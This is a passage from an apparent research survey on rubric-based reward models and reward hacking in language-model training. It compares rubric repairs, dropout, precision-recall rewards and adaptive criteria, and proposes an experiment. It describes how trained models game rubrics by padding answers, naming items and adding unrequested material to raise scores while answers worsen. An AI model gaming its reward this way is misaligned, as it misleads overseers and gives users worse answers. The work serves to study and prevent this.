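| Weighted sum with a relevance criterion | +3.0 | −4.6 | −0.5 | 34.2 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric with partial credit | +1.8 | −2.7 | −1.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall rating from the judge | +1.4 | −4.5 | −1.2 | 36.7 |
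| Protocol-level rubric | +2.2 | −5.8 | −2.2 | 36.8 |
| Protocol-level rubric with a relevance criterion | −3.9 | −9.4 | −0.2 | 43.1 |

If an edit predicts the outcome of training, rewards that give more credit for the fault it introduces should lead to less appropriate answers. The correlations for naming an item (−0.93) and the needless test (−0.88) fit this well. The correlation for deleting the key advice is 0.13, which is close to zero and in the wrong direction. All seven rewards barely penalised that omission, so this edit couldn't distinguish between them.

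The two high correlations depend on the best and worst rewards. Among the other five, the correlation is about 0 for naming an item and −0.37 for the needless test. The relevance criterion also measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, which partly explains the good result in the last row. The edits identified the worst reward before training but didn't reliably rank the middle five.

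Changing how the points combine helped more than several other remedies. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing weight from trivial ones left appropriateness at 25.3, and limiting answers to half the maximum length left it at 27.1. But no reward in the table restored the model's original score of 54.1. Adding material still raises the score under a protocol-level rubric, because the groups' scores are summed, and answers grew to about three times their original length.

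The edits predicted differences between subjects less well. Naming an item earned 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue, 1.3 in writing and −0.8 in science. After training with the weighted sum, a more general measure of appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 7.1 in dialogue and 11.2 in science, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Medicine had both the largest gain from naming an item and the largest fall after training, but science fell further than dialogue even though naming an item earned nothing in science. Adding correct but unrequested material earned points in science, but it earned even more in writing, where the answers improved. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the result for writing.

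### Training on repaired rubrics

The tests used to repair a rubric have some practical value if the repair leads to a better model after training. RubricArmor uses deliberately bad responses to repair rubrics. Yang and colleagues used it to generate rubrics for 2,000 real user queries, then trained three models with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They compared the results with those of four other rubric generators on five measures for each model. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons. ChasingTail led narrowly in the other two, both win rates for the 7-billion-parameter model, until the evaluation corrected for length and style.

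The gains varied considerably. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, RubricArmor raised the smallest model's length-corrected win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while ChasingTail raised it to 22.8%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, RubricArmor raised the rate only from 40.0% to 42.4%. Yang and colleagues describe the length- and style-corrected results as indirect evidence that their rubrics reduce reward hacking.

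Their figures also allow a rough test of whether a rubric generator's accuracy before training predicts results after it. Before training, they had measured how often each generator's rubrics scored the better of two responses higher. Ranking the five generators by this accuracy gives a similar order to ranking them by the trained models' win rates, with a rank correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 for the six win rates that correct for length or style. This is encouraging, but five generators is a small sample. The result may also resemble the one for software tests, where average scores helped compare the models that wrote the tests but were little help in judging individual suites.

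*Rubricon* reports a smaller comparison. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with *Rubricon*'s rubrics and once with rubrics from recursive rubric decomposition, the strongest alternative in their earlier tests. They then used the physicians' rubrics to grade both trained models' answers to 500 new prompts. The model trained on *Rubricon*'s rubrics was ahead at every checkpoint and scored 4.5% higher at the end. The difference was 0.0315 on the reward scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0207 to 0.0427.

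A higher HealthBench score doesn't rule out reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics as rewarding the presence of content, so longer and more complete answers can score well while getting worse in other ways. *Rubricon* reports no rubric-free comparison that could detect this.

Both experiments support repairing rubrics, but neither shows that an adequacy score predicts reward hacking. The repairs changed the wording, number and balance of the criteria together, so the improvement could come from any of these. Neither project compared the competing rubrics' mutation scores or exploit rates with the amount of hacking after training. *Rubricon* also compares only two sets of rubrics, which is too few to establish a correlation.

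### The same rubric with a different reward

A developer can also change how training uses the rubric without rewriting it. The method in *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria at each step and scores all responses to a prompt on the rest. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion then earns no reward when that criterion is missing, while a generally better response keeps most of its advantage.

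Removing about half the criteria raised the average score that the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. In medicine, the peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit came mainly from a smaller decline after the peak. Removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse, at 27.0% in medicine, possibly because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

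Redundant criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing near-duplicates together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the stronger judge's score further.

Dropout changes the trained model without changing the full rubric's coverage or mutation score. A score calculated from the rubric alone therefore can't predict the outcome unless we also know how training will use the rubric.

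Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, change the reward more directly. They treat the usual rubric score as recall, *R*, the share of the wanted content that a response contains. They add precision, *P*, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward combines the two:

$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

A larger β gives more weight to recall. With β = 1, a response with perfect recall and a precision of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.67, and adding more useless sentences lowers it further.

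This would help with the original refund rubric, which gives both emails full marks. The bad email, at 146 words, has 11 sentences after its greeting. If the judge considers 4 of them necessary and true, precision is 0.36 and the reward is 0.53. The good email has 5 sentences after its greeting, and if 4 count, its reward is 0.89. Even if the judge believes the false promises and counts 5 sentences in the bad email instead of 4, that email's reward rises only to 0.63.

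Ryu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical rubrics with several rewards. GPT-5.4, which was not given a rubric, compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Rubric score | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 3.1% |
| Weighted sum with criteria against padding and errors | 37.6 | 4.3% |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4 | 8.5% |
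| New criteria during training | 38.7 | 10.6% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 65.4% |
| Precision and recall | 32.5 | 68.0% |

The criteria in the second row covered exactly the faults that had appeared, so a test of coverage would have shown an improvement, but the win rate rose by only 1.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that each new criterion gives a single verdict on the whole response, so a response that has already failed loses nothing more by adding padding or errors, whereas precision falls with each bad sentence. A second reason is that two criteria among many carry little weight compared with the points that extra content can earn.

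Under the last two rewards, the training judge assessed much the same qualities as GPT-5.4 did afterwards, which may explain part of their lead. Ryu and colleagues also tried writing precision criteria from real faults, which they found by comparing the untrained model's answers with those of a model already trained on the rubric. These criteria gave a win rate of 20.7%, compared with 44.0% when the judge only checked whether each sentence was necessary and correct. With a different evaluator prompt, the win rates were 88.6% for the criteria and 84.6% for the general check, so it is unclear whether knowing the faults in advance helps more.

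### Adding criteria as the policy changes

Rezaei and colleagues try to keep the rubric up to date during training. Before each update, they compare eight pairs of responses to a prompt, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version. A language model turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, usually about eight per prompt. Models trained this way did up to 8% better than models trained on the fixed rubrics.

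They also give a formal reason to care about coverage. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum that includes both the rubric's criteria and some missing ones. Let *g_U* be the direction of the update under the true reward, *g_R* the direction under the rubric, and *w_I* the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\right]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

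The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters θ. The last term is the sum of the missing weights, so halving that sum halves the largest possible error in the update.

The formula gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. For example, leaving out a requirement doesn't change the update if every response already meets it. The proof assumes that every existing criterion is correct and that the judge makes no mistakes. In practice, nobody knows the weights of the missing requirements, and an ordinary coverage figure counts requirements without weighting them.

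Ryu and colleagues' comparison suggests that adding new criteria only partly solves the problem. Their version of the method raised the medical win rate from 3.1% to 10.6%, so GPT-5.4 still usually preferred the untrained model. New criteria can cover a fault that the tests missed, but they are still part of a weighted sum, so points from other criteria can make up for that fault.

### The missing experiment

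No published study appears to correlate a rubric's coverage, mutation score or exploit rate with reward hacking after training. Zhang's study of leaky test suites did something similar for code, and an equivalent experiment for rubrics could work as follows:

1. Take 2,000 instructions with rubrics that experts have reviewed, and make 24 versions of the whole collection. Some versions lack criteria, some have vaguer wording and some have different weights. Adding harmless filler to some of them keeps length from tracking quality.
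2. Before training, measure each version's coverage, mutation score and exploit rate, using defects that played no part in writing the rubrics. Also measure how much the reward changes when someone pads the untrained model's answers.
3. Train the same model on each version, with the same judge and number of steps, and repeat each run at least once.
4. At regular intervals, have people compare the trained and untrained models' answers to new instructions without seeing the rubrics. Count a run as reward hacking if its rubric score rises while its answers get worse.
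5. Correlate each measurement with the size of the decline, and check whether it predicts better than the number of criteria alone.

People are important in step 4 because model judges can give opposite results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges compared a trained science model with the untrained one, without using a rubric. When ties are excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it 90.3% of the time. A developer could therefore find strong or weak evidence of hacking in the same run, depending on the judge.

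The experiment has to compare whole collections of rubrics because what a policy learns on one prompt can affect its answers to others. A policy that learns to pad its answers under weak rubrics may also pad them under strong ones, which would hide the difference between individual rubrics in the same run. With 24 collections, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.75. That would show that a measurement has some predictive value, but it probably wouldn't be enough to choose between two predictive measurements.
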